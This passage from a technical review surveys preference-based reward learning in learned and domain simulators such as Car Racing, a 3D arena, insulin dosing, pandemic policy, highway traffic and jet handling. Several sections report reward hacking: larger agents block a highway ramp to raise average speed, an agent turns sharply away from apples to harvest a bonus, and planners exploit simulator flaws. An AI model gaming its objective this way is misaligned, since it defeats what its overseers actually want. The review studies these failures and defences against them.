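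This test provides little evidence about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues wrote its dynamics by hand. They also set λ to zero, so a question could place the agent anywhere in the square in a single step. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. When the starting position did not change, ReQueST performed no better than the baselines and sometimes worse.

Car Racing, a game in the Gym collection, is a harder test. The agent sees a randomly generated track from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It earns 10 points for each new patch of road and loses 1 for each step off the road. Here the researchers did learn the simulator, from recordings of a random policy. ReQueST again beat the baselines, whose queries rarely covered unsafe driving, and removing the low-reward queries reduced its performance most. Unlike in the square, it worked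 best when every imagined state followed from the previous one under the learned dynamics.

Collecting recordings by driving at random is unsafe. Reddy and colleagues argue that reusing the simulator spreads the harm from accidents over many later tasks, and they suggest using safe demonstrations as an alternative.

### Human recordings of a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the random driver and the simulated user with people. The agent sees an arena in first person, and its task is to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determines an ordinary learning agent's reward, so that agent can earn a high reward by pushing the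 blocks apart. Any contact with the blocks counts as unsafe.

Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, with instructions not to fall or touch the blocks. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 recordings, or 10 million frames. One contractor gave the feedback in 10 hours, drawing a curve for each 50-frame clip to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The curve rose as the agent neared an apple and dropped to its lowest value near an edge or a block. The first 500 curves were for clips of random actions, and the next 200 were for clips that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward.

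In the cliff version, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that received the true reward. R2D2 fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes the contractors made while recording. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average, and R2D2's ate all three. A random agent ate one and fell in about half the episodes.

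In the block version, R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart and ate almost nothing. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, although it often touched the blocks in the smaller arenas.

The kind of feedback also affected performance. When Rahtz and colleagues used good, neutral and unsafe labels instead of curves, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. But the curves rewarded closeness, so the agent would have scored highest by standing beside an apple forever. The researchers therefore added a 100-point bonus for when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

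Two practical problems would be worse on a physical machine. Planning a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 computers. The reward model's error on held-out curves also did not reliably predict the agent's performance, so the researchers chose the model's settings by running agents in the game. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in the real world. The training accidents they report are the contractors' mistakes and exclude any accidents during this tuning.

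### Fewer trials with MoP-RL

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) had the teacher compare clips generated in the learned simulator. Their method, MoP-RL, uses clips that the planner already produces. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best under the current learned reward, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. The sequences improve from mostly poor in early rounds to mostly good in the last, which gives the teacher varied behaviour to compare. The teacher is then shown the pairs predicted to be most informative.

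MoP-RL can also pre-train its reward model from a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to copy them, then runs this policy inside the learned simulator with different proportions of random actions. It labels each run as better than a noisier run from the same starting state. These comparisons roughly fit the reward model to the task before the teacher answers any queries, and because the runs are simulated, no real machine has to carry out the noisy behaviour.

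The table separates the trials, or rollouts, that each method needed before and after the first preference. "Itch" is the robot-arm scratching task from Assistive Gym.

| Task | Method | Rollouts before | Rollouts after | Preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, positions | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 60 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 60 | 100% success |
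| Maze, images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 25% success |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 69% success |
| Itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 80 | return of −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 80 | return of −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the rollouts after the first preference, where MoP-RL needs far fewer than PEBBLE. In the maze with positions, however, MoP-RL needed 1,030 rollouts in total and PEBBLE 350. If several users share the learned simulator and each would otherwise need a fresh PEBBLE run, MoP-RL needs fewer rollouts in total from the fourth user onwards (1,120 against 1,400). In the maze with images, MoP-RL performed better than PEBBLE with fewer rollouts in total, even for one user.

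The itch result is weaker evidence because it rests on four test runs per method. Liu and colleagues also simplified the task by limiting the state to the force and the vector from the arm to the itch, which leaves out most of the distractor features that might mislead a reward model. In every task, an error-free program gave the preferences. In all but the maze with positions, the simulator was trained on data from an agent seeking unfamiliar states, not on safe recordings.

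### DROPJ: a user drives inside the simulator

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person produce the clips. Their method, DROPJ, also asks for the reason behind a preference when safety is involved. In Car Racing it has four steps:

1. The researchers drive 600 episodes of the game and train a simulator on the recordings. One network compresses each image into 32 numbers. Another, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. A third turns the prediction back into an image.
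2. A user drives inside this simulator with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, and deliberately leaves the road at times.
3. The program picks random pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The user says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. In the game, the controller imagines 15 action sequences of 15 steps each, such as turning left and then driving straight. It carries out the first four steps of the best sequence and plans again.

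The user's driving replaces ReQueST's search for questions. In the researchers' version of ReQueST, synthesising one 50-step clip took over three minutes, so the 75 clips used for one of its best models took four hours. The ten drives took five minutes and produced more varied clips. With the same kind of labels, they also led to higher returns, though the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06).

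The safety answers change the label μ in the cross-entropy loss. For a given label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a gap between the two clips' total rewards of

$$R_1-R_2=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

| User's answers | Label μ | Reward gap that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | no limit |
| Both are safe, the first is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
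| Both are safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

If the second clip is better, the label is 0 or 0.25 and the gap is negative. Training on an ordinary preference moves the clips' predicted rewards toward a modest gap, while training on a safety answer keeps widening it. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that such rewards put safety first. It shows that when the model is undecided, a safety answer pushes the rewards apart twice as strongly as an ordinary preference. This gives the agent an incentive to be safe but does not limit how often it does something unsafe. The scheme also treats all unsafe clips alike, so brushing the grass gets the same label as driving straight across it.

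### Results on Car Racing and the obstacle version

One person gave the main set of 500 answers in about 66 minutes. Asking about safety added less than a second per question. The researchers tested each trained system on ten episodes. With the safety questions, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, both without ties (p = 0.004) and with them (p = 0.02). It slowed down for bends where the other versions sometimes ran wide. This caution came with a significantly lower return than plain preferences that allowed ties. For comparison, an agent trained in the game on the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

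A second person then answered all the questions independently. Excluding skipped questions, the two disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The reward model trained on the second person's answers gave an average return of 2,086 with no time on the grass, close to the first person's result. A comparison of two people who had learned the same labelling rules cannot show how much users in general would differ.

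Wrong answers about unsafe clips did far more damage than wrong answers about safe ones. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road, but driving broke down once they changed more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips.

The obstacle version adds other cars and potholes, which slow the car. This version used 800 recordings, 60 drives inside the simulator and 1,500 preferences. The user names the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard has its own label weight. With potholes but no other cars, a weight of 1 for both hazards (grass and potholes) and 0.75 for ordinary preferences gave better driving and fewer accidents than a weight of 1 for everything. When the pothole weight was lowered to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the grass weight instead had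 the opposite effect.

The effects of the weights were harder to control with other cars on the track. Reducing the weight for ordinary preferences led to fewer collisions but more pothole hits and more driving on grass. Reducing the weight for collisions from 1 to 0.98 increased collisions and also pothole hits, because collisions pushed the car into potholes. An engineer who set the weights one hazard at a time could miss such interactions.

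### When the learned simulator is wrong

A planner can exploit mistakes in the learned dynamics as well as in the learned reward. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose learned simulator lets the agent pass through a wall. In one clip the agent reaches the goal in three steps by going through the wall, and in another it takes seven steps to go around it. A person comparing the two may prefer the shorter route, which would train the reward model to favour a route that is impossible in the real maze.

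They propose asking which clip is more realistic and using the answer to correct the dynamics. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, with the log-probability of the clip under the simulator in place of its total reward. For clips of one step, this reduces to

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the simulator gives to the two steps. Suppose it gives 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it. It then predicts that a person will find stopping more realistic with probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the person does choose stopping, training raises the 0.2 and lowers the 0.6.

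In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2% when the program asked about places where several versions of the simulator disagreed, and to 93.2% when it spread its questions evenly. A program that knew the true dynamics gave all the answers. Realism questions are a poor substitute for recordings, since Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded steps when learning the dynamics from scratch.

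Ordinary preferences cannot repair the simulator at all. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on the return lost by a policy planned in a learned simulator when people compare recorded trajectories. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it has the form

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{a\,C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}}+\frac{b\,C_R}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

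*N*ₒ is the number of recorded steps, *N*ₚ is the number of comparisons, and *a* and *b* do not depend on the amount of data. *C*_T and *C*_R grow as the recordings and the comparisons, respectively, cover the best policy's behaviour less well. If the two terms are 0.3 and 0.2, quadrupling the number of comparisons reduces the total from 0.5 to 0.4, but adding more comparisons cannot bring it below 0.3.

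The bound applies to a pessimistic policy, which subtracts a penalty wherever the dynamics or the reward is uncertain. The controllers in ReQueST and DROPJ don't penalize uncertain dynamics, and MoP-RL's planner adds a bonus for unfamiliar states.

Dangerous states are the hardest case, because safe recordings leave them out by design. Rahtz and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by removing every recording that contained an accident, retraining the simulator and collecting new feedback. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractor had given the lowest value to being near the edge, which the safe recordings did show, so the agent could learn to keep away without seeing a fall. This approach requires a warning zone before the danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such zone, since the cup is safe until the grip opens. The researchers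 suggest recording drops of plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator generalises to porcelain.

Their simulator also generated false hazards. If the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, it placed them arbitrarily. The researchers avoided this by choosing starting positions from which the blocks were visible, which an operator in a real building could not always do.

Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures and controlled accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers, alongside safe recordings. Their own recordings of Car Racing contain some unsafe driving. They report zero unsafe states during training because they count only what the agent does, whereas Rahtz and colleagues also counted the contractors' mistakes.

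Their simulator sometimes produced images too distorted to judge, and users could skip those clips. Both people skipped 172 of 600 pairs, for this and other reasons. The missing answers are probably mostly from situations where the simulator is least accurate, so the reward model learns least about the situations most likely to mislead the planner.

With 25 recordings instead of 600, the simulator could hardly reproduce a bend, yet DROPJ's car still drove well and mostly stayed on the road. With 10 recordings, the car could barely drive. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass in the game reduced performance only slightly, but changing both reduced it a lot. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green.

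## Simulators of medicine, epidemics, traffic and flight

A *domain simulator* represents a particular real system, such as a person with diabetes or a highway junction. Specialists write its equations, so researchers do not have to fit the dynamics to an agent's recordings. Reward learning has been tested in simulators of insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions, mixed traffic, car driving and fast-jet handling. In several of these tasks, harm can appear long after the action that caused it, and reasonable people disagree about what the reward should be.

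### The simulated systems

The sizes of the first three tasks below come from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The flight tasks come from *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023).

| Task | State | Action | Steps per episode | Main aims in the true reward |
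|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin dosing | 96 numbers | one insulin dose | 5,760 (20 days) | health or cost, and survival |
| Pandemic restrictions | 312 numbers | tighten, keep or relax | 192 (one per day) | few critical cases, loose and stable rules |
| Highway traffic | 50 numbers | 10 accelerations | 300 | short journeys, gentle driving |
| Fast-jet handling | position, attitude, speed and acceleration of two jets | pitch, roll, yaw and thrust | 20–25 (about one per second) | depends on the manoeuvre |

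The insulin task uses the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, a condition in which the body makes little or no insulin. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list type 2 for the same simulator, apparently by mistake.) The simulated patient eats meals and wears a sensor that measures blood glucose with some error. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of readings and doses, then chooses the next dose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) calls the simulator "FDA-approved", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration, and later papers repeat the phrase. Whatever the simulator's exact regulatory status, the phrase applies only to the model of the patient, not to the rewards that researchers have added or any policy trained on them.

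One of these rewards measures health:

$$r=-10\left[3.5506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353}-3.7932\right)\right]^2-10u$$

Here *b* is blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and *u* is the insulin dose. The first term is zero at about 139. It falls to −25 at both 70 and 280, and to −56 at 50, so a drop is penalized much more than a rise of the same size. If the patient dies, the reward is −10¹³. A second reward measures financial cost, subtracting 0.32 for each unit of insulin and about 0.13 for each reading below 70, with the same penalty for death. High blood glucose carries no penalty under the second reward, as long as the patient survives.

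The pandemic simulator divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people, with data from Austin, Texas. The agent sees test results but not the true number of infections, and moves among five stages of restrictions, from 0 to 4. One version of the reward is

$$r=-10C-0.1\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{1.5}-0.02\,|\Delta s|-10P$$

where *C* is the share of people who are critically ill, *s* is the stage and Δ*s* is its change since the previous day. *P* is a political cost that applies only when the agent tightens restrictions while few people are ill. It is 1 if nobody was infected, critically ill or dead the day before, and shrinks to 0 as their share rises to 0.5%. Having 1% of the population critically ill costs 0.1 per day, the same as the strictest stage. Tightening restrictions with no infections costs 10, as much as 100 days at the strictest stage. A single stage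 number thus stands for all economic harm, and a formula stands for public opinion.

The traffic task uses Flow, the simulator that produced the highway-merging recordings in D4RL. The agent controls a few automated cars and observes the positions and speeds of these cars and the ones directly ahead and behind. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each driver go as fast as possible but slow down when too close to the car in front. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that even the demonstrations of "human" driving can come from this formula.

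### Competing rewards for the same task

Pan and colleagues trained agents on one reward, the *proxy*, and scored them on another, which they treated as the true reward. They wrote nine such pairs for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies had the right aims but weighted them wrongly. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as journey time with average speed, or measured the right quantity over too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

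In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by enlarging the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In four cases the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour, which they call a *phase transition*.

The clearest example is a simulation in which automated cars merge onto a highway from a ramp, with average speed as the proxy reward. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all ten drive at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays on the ramp, its passenger never arrives, but the other nine cars drive at 25 and the average rises to 22.5.

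In the pandemic task, the proxy reward left out the political penalty. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before the danger was visible, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy counts as a failure here because the true reward penalizes early action so heavily, though many public health officials might welcome it.

The insulin task raises the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues used cost as the true reward and health as the proxy, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood glucose, but the additional insulin cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, using health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. A policy that protects the patient at high cost is therefore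 a failure in one study and a success in the other, even though both use the same simulator.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in other ways. Giving the automated cars finer control over their acceleration left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true return. More testing for infections gave the pandemic agent better information but slightly lowered its true return. The two rewards were strongly and positively correlated in most tasks, even for agents that exploited the proxy, and were negatively correlated only in the ramp task with average speed.

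If nobody can observe the true reward, an operator might compare a new policy with an older, trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that measure how far the two policies' actions differ, and checked how often a bad policy got a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. One detector reached 88% on the pandemic task but only 57% on a traffic task, and another scored 45% on the pandemic task. No detector worked on all five tasks.

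Pan and colleagues wrote every proxy reward in these experiments by hand, without using preferences. The experiments show what an agent may do if a learned reward contains the same kind of error.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues explain why a good correlation between two rewards offers so little protection. When people drive, higher average speeds usually go with shorter journeys. But drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary driving provides no evidence of how the two rewards compare in that situation. The same limitation applies to a reward learned from comparisons of ordinary behaviour.

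Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. It occurs when a policy trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They proved a bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ge\frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

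Each Δ is the gain in average reward over the base policy, each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, and *c* is the correlation between the two rewards. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how unusual the new policy's states and actions are compared with the base policy's. It is 1 if they are on average twice as common as under the base policy. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With χ² = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

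The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the base policy. They compared a penalty on unusual actions with one on unusual combinations of state and action. The table gives the median true return over five runs with chi-squared penalties.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
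| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the insulin task, penalising unusual actions did not help. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step, which barely changes its actions, but over many hours the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. Penalising unusual states detects this drift. On the pandemic task, the best version penalised only unusual states and reached −10.24, closing only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by its true return, which a hospital or highway operator could not do.

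*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* combines these proxies with preferences. Its method, PBRR, learns a correction to add to the hand-written proxy. In each round, a simulated teacher compares episodes from the current policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few experts. When the proxy ranks a pair correctly, training keeps the correction close to zero. When the ranking is wrong, training mainly lowers the reward of the rejected episode instead of raising that of the preferred one, which suits proxies that overrate some bad behaviour.

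After two updates, PBRR earned much more true reward than every alternative on the pandemic and insulin tasks. On traffic, learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Learning from scratch sometimes caught up on the other tasks, but its results rose and fell as preferences accumulated. A user who didn't know the true reward would not know when to stop collecting them. Each result averages only three runs. PBRR also kept its advantage when the reference policy started from random settings, which suggests the reference mainly has to provide a contrast.

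The teacher in these tests compares whole episodes, partly because human judgements of short segments may depend on what happens afterwards. For insulin, that means comparing two 20-day treatments. The experiments used a formula as the teacher because collecting so many answers from experts would cost too much, so they don't show how well a doctor could make these comparisons.

### EARS: preferences without any experience

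EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a reward without running the simulator. A language model plays two roles, a stakeholder who wants something from the task and a facilitator who helps define it. Through these roles, the model uses a task description and the code for the agent's observations to settle on a small set of measurable features, such as the share of people who are critically ill. It writes each feature as a short program and estimates how low or high the feature's total could be over an episode.

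The second stage sets the weights:

1. The program draws random totals within those ranges. Each set of totals is an imagined episode.
2. It selects a pair of imagined episodes that differ in at most two features and on which the rewards still under consideration disagree most.
3. A labeller chooses the better episode.
4. The program adjusts the weights to fit the answers, and repeats.

Suppose the features are the daily share of critically ill people and the severity of restrictions on a scale from 0 to 1, both summed over 192 days. Episode A has totals of 0.5 and 150, and episode B has 1.5 and 40. With penalty weights *p* for illness and *q* for restrictions, the total penalty is 0.5*p* + 150*q* for A and 1.5*p* + 40*q* for B. A preference for B implies that *p* is less than 110 times *q*. With enough such answers, the program can narrow down the ratio of *p* to *q*. It never checks whether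 either episode could happen, so a pair may include a harmless epidemic with no restrictions.

No people provided labels in these experiments. In one set of tests, the answers were based on the true reward. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS achieved Trajectory Alignment Coefficients, which measure agreement between rankings, of 0.73 and 0.94 for two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the health and cost rewards in the insulin task. For a traffic reward equal to the average speed, it achieved 0.90. These figures are somewhat favourable to EARS because of how the answers were produced. The true reward applies to real simulator steps and cannot be applied to imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute labeller to the ranking of the same 500 episodes that they later used for scoring. The learner had no direct access to those episodes, but they influenced the answers it was trained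 on.

In the other tests, a language model read a description of the goal and answered the questions. The "realistic" description resembles what a careful official or doctor might write. A language model that had seen the reward's code wrote the "detailed" description, which includes exact trade-offs. The table compares EARS with asking a language model to write the reward directly from the same description.

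| True reward | Realistic: direct, EARS | Detailed: direct, EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.37, −0.43 | −0.14, 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without it | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.58, 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.27, 0.85 | 0.21, 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.27, −0.03 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.97 |

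The sign of the −0.43 score for the pandemic is uncertain. Traffic is the only case that the paper's discussion lists as one where EARS did worse than direct prompting, which would require the pandemic score to be positive. Even the 0.32 with a detailed description is weak. If there were no ties, the learned reward ordered about two-thirds of the pairs correctly.

In the pandemic task, the features were probably adequate, because answers from the true reward led to a score of 0.73. The language model's answers were weaker, but the realistic description only specifies that the agent should be very hesitant to tighten restrictions when infections are low. Nobody could infer from this that one such decision should be penalized as much as 100 days at the strictest stage. A low score may therefore be due as much to the extreme penalty in the reward formula as to a misunderstanding by the language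 model.

In the traffic and pandemic simulators, EARS reproduced the simpler rewards well but the fuller ones poorly. The simpler rewards are the proxies that led to bad behaviour in Pan and colleagues' experiments. For example, EARS closely matched the reward for average speed, scoring 0.95, but that reward can lead cars to block a ramp.

The fuller traffic reward is also flawed, because it can score a step with a crash higher than a step with hard braking. It gives 0 for any step with a crash. Otherwise it starts with a speed score between 0 and 1 and subtracts penalties for small gaps and for acceleration above a comfortable limit. If every car drives at half the target speed, the speed score is 0.5. If the automated cars then brake at an average of 1.1 against a limit of 0.1, the penalty is 1 and the total is −0.5. This is lower than the 0 for a crash, although a crash may also forfeit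 later rewards.

When the researchers replaced the features with the simulator's raw observations, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07, because most of the questions then concerned irrelevant quantities. With good features, learning from imagined episodes needed fewer answers than fitting a neural network to real episodes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policy on the learned rewards because training in these simulators is slow. The episodes used for scoring may include few, if any, blocked ramps or deliberately undertreated patients, so a policy trained on the reward could still produce these outcomes even if the coefficient is high. The researchers also want to test whether experts can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

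### Driving with a person ready to take over

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) derives preferences from a supervisor's corrections in the driving simulator MetaDrive. A program forecasts where the car will go if the driving agent repeats its current action, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the path leads off the road or into another vehicle, the supervisor takes control. The method treats the correction as a preference for the supervisor's action over the agent's, in the current state and in the next few predicted states.

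This lets the car learn about dangerous positions without entering them. But the method assumes that the same correction would be right all along the predicted path. Steering left may avoid a barrier now but be too late, or too sharp, a second later. Cai and colleagues proved a bound with one term for states that the preferences don't cover and another for wrong preferences. Predicting further ahead reduces the first term but can increase the second.

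In tests without a supervisor, the trained agents reached a high success rate with less practice than agents trained with an earlier method that also learns from interventions. The experiments covered driving and robot-arm tasks, with both trained networks and real people as supervisors. The method trains the policy directly on the preferences, without learning a reward function, so only the policy or the method itself can transfer if the car or the road changes.

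### Reward trees for fast jets

Experienced pilots can recognise good handling but may be unable to explain what makes it good. Bewley and colleagues wanted to turn such judgements into a reward that people could read. They built three tasks in which an agent flies one jet relative to another: turning to follow a jet on a straight path, chasing one that moves erratically, and approaching a runway, where the second jet marks the ideal landing position. The simple physics includes gravity and air resistance.

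Formulas took the place of pilots. For the chase, the true reward is

$$r=-\left(|d-20|+10\,\ell+5\,\rho+100\,[\text{altitude}<50]\right)$$

where *d* is the distance to the other jet, ℓ is how far that jet is from the line of sight and ρ is the roll angle. The bracket equals 1 below the safe altitude and 0 otherwise. The landing formula has 15 terms, including engine thrust, g-force and touching the ground too early. The researchers spent several hours adjusting the formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable.

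A *reward tree* sorts each step of a flight with yes-or-no rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The rules lead to a *leaf*, which holds one reward value. The program builds the tree in four stages:

1. It estimates a total score for each flight from the preferences, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It divides each flight's score evenly among its steps, and gives each leaf the average of the steps that fall into it.
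3. It adds the rule that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences, and repeats.
4. It removes rules whose contribution does not justify the tree's extra size.

Suppose two 20-step flights have scores of −20 and −100, which is −1 and −5 per step. If a leaf contains three steps from the first and one from the second, its reward is (3 × −1 + 1 × −5) / 4 = −2. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same tasks, reports that choosing rules by the Bradley–Terry loss was much slower and more likely to overfit.

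With 1,000 error-free preferences over 200 flights, the final trees had about 20 leaves. The table gives the median loss of true return over ten runs, scaled so that planning with the true reward scores 0 and acting at random scores 1.

| | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Reward tree | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |

A negative loss means the agent did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to plan with. On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the neural networks did but led to worse flying, so the more accurate reward again did not train the better agent.

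An engineer can find faults in a tree by inspecting it, whereas a neural network would have to be tested. The best chase tree had 17 leaves and had learned the altitude limit. Agents using it went below the limit in 8 of 500 flights. It had not learned the ideal distance of 20, since none of its rules used a distance below 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for being far away, which the researchers traced to a single step of one good flight. They could also explain the low reward below the safe altitude. The teacher had preferred the safe flight in all 49 comparisons between a flight that went too low and one that reached the neighbouring safe leaf without doing so.

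With both kinds of reward model, about 20% of answers could be wrong before performance dropped noticeably. The Bradley–Terry model generated these errors, so they fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. The 30 features available to the trees also included everything in the true reward, chosen with help from aerospace engineers. A real pilot may attend to something missing from the list, and two pilots may disagree. Bewley and colleagues leave tests with pilots to future work.

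The agents planned with a learned model of the jet's motion, which the researchers had fitted to 100,000 steps of random control. At about one step per second, that is nearly 28 hours of random flying, which would crash a real jet.

### How these tasks differ from walking and reaching

Imitation alone is not enough to do well in these simulators. The base policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests earned much less than policies trained on the true reward, with the largest gap in the pandemic task. On the Hopper recordings, a meaningless reward often worked as well as the true one, so the simulators are better than those recordings for testing whether a method has learned a reward at all.

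Episodes in these simulators can involve fewer or more decisions than episodes in Walker, a simulated walking task. A jet makes 20 to 25 decisions per episode, Walker 1,000 and the insulin agent 5,760. The episodes differ much more in the time they represent, which is 25 seconds for Walker and 20 days for the insulin agent. A 50-step segment covers 1.25 seconds of walking, just over four hours of insulin treatment or 50 days of an epidemic. Comparing whole episodes avoids cutting off later consequences, but each answer then applies to every step without showing which ones mattered. Bewley and colleagues could spread a flight's score evenly over 20 steps and still learn useful rules. Spreading a score over 5,760 steps would make the effect of one bad insulin dose almost undetectable.

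Harm is also easier to miss in a short clip. When Walker stumbles, it usually falls within about a second. A patient who receives too little insulin may still look fine when the clip ends, and under the cost reward the clip scores higher because it used less insulin. A simulated teacher that adds up the rewards within the clip would therefore prefer it. A doctor who judged by regret would count the expected harm, if they could foresee it from the readings shown.

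The running tasks have one dominant aim, so most errors in the weights hardly matter. In the insulin and pandemic tasks, the weights determine what good behaviour is, and comparisons are poorly suited to learning very large weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 10 between two episodes makes the answer almost certain, so no practical number of answers could distinguish a penalty of 20 for death from one of 10¹³. With a penalty of 20, an agent would accept a 1% risk of killing the patient for any gain above 0.2, which is one reason to learn safety costs separately from the reward.

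## Learning safety limits from preferences

A single reward that adds up speed, comfort and harm lets time saved pay for crashes, and comparisons alone can hardly teach a penalty large enough to prevent this. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps harm separate. Each step has a *cost* c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

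where *d* is the limit on expected cost.

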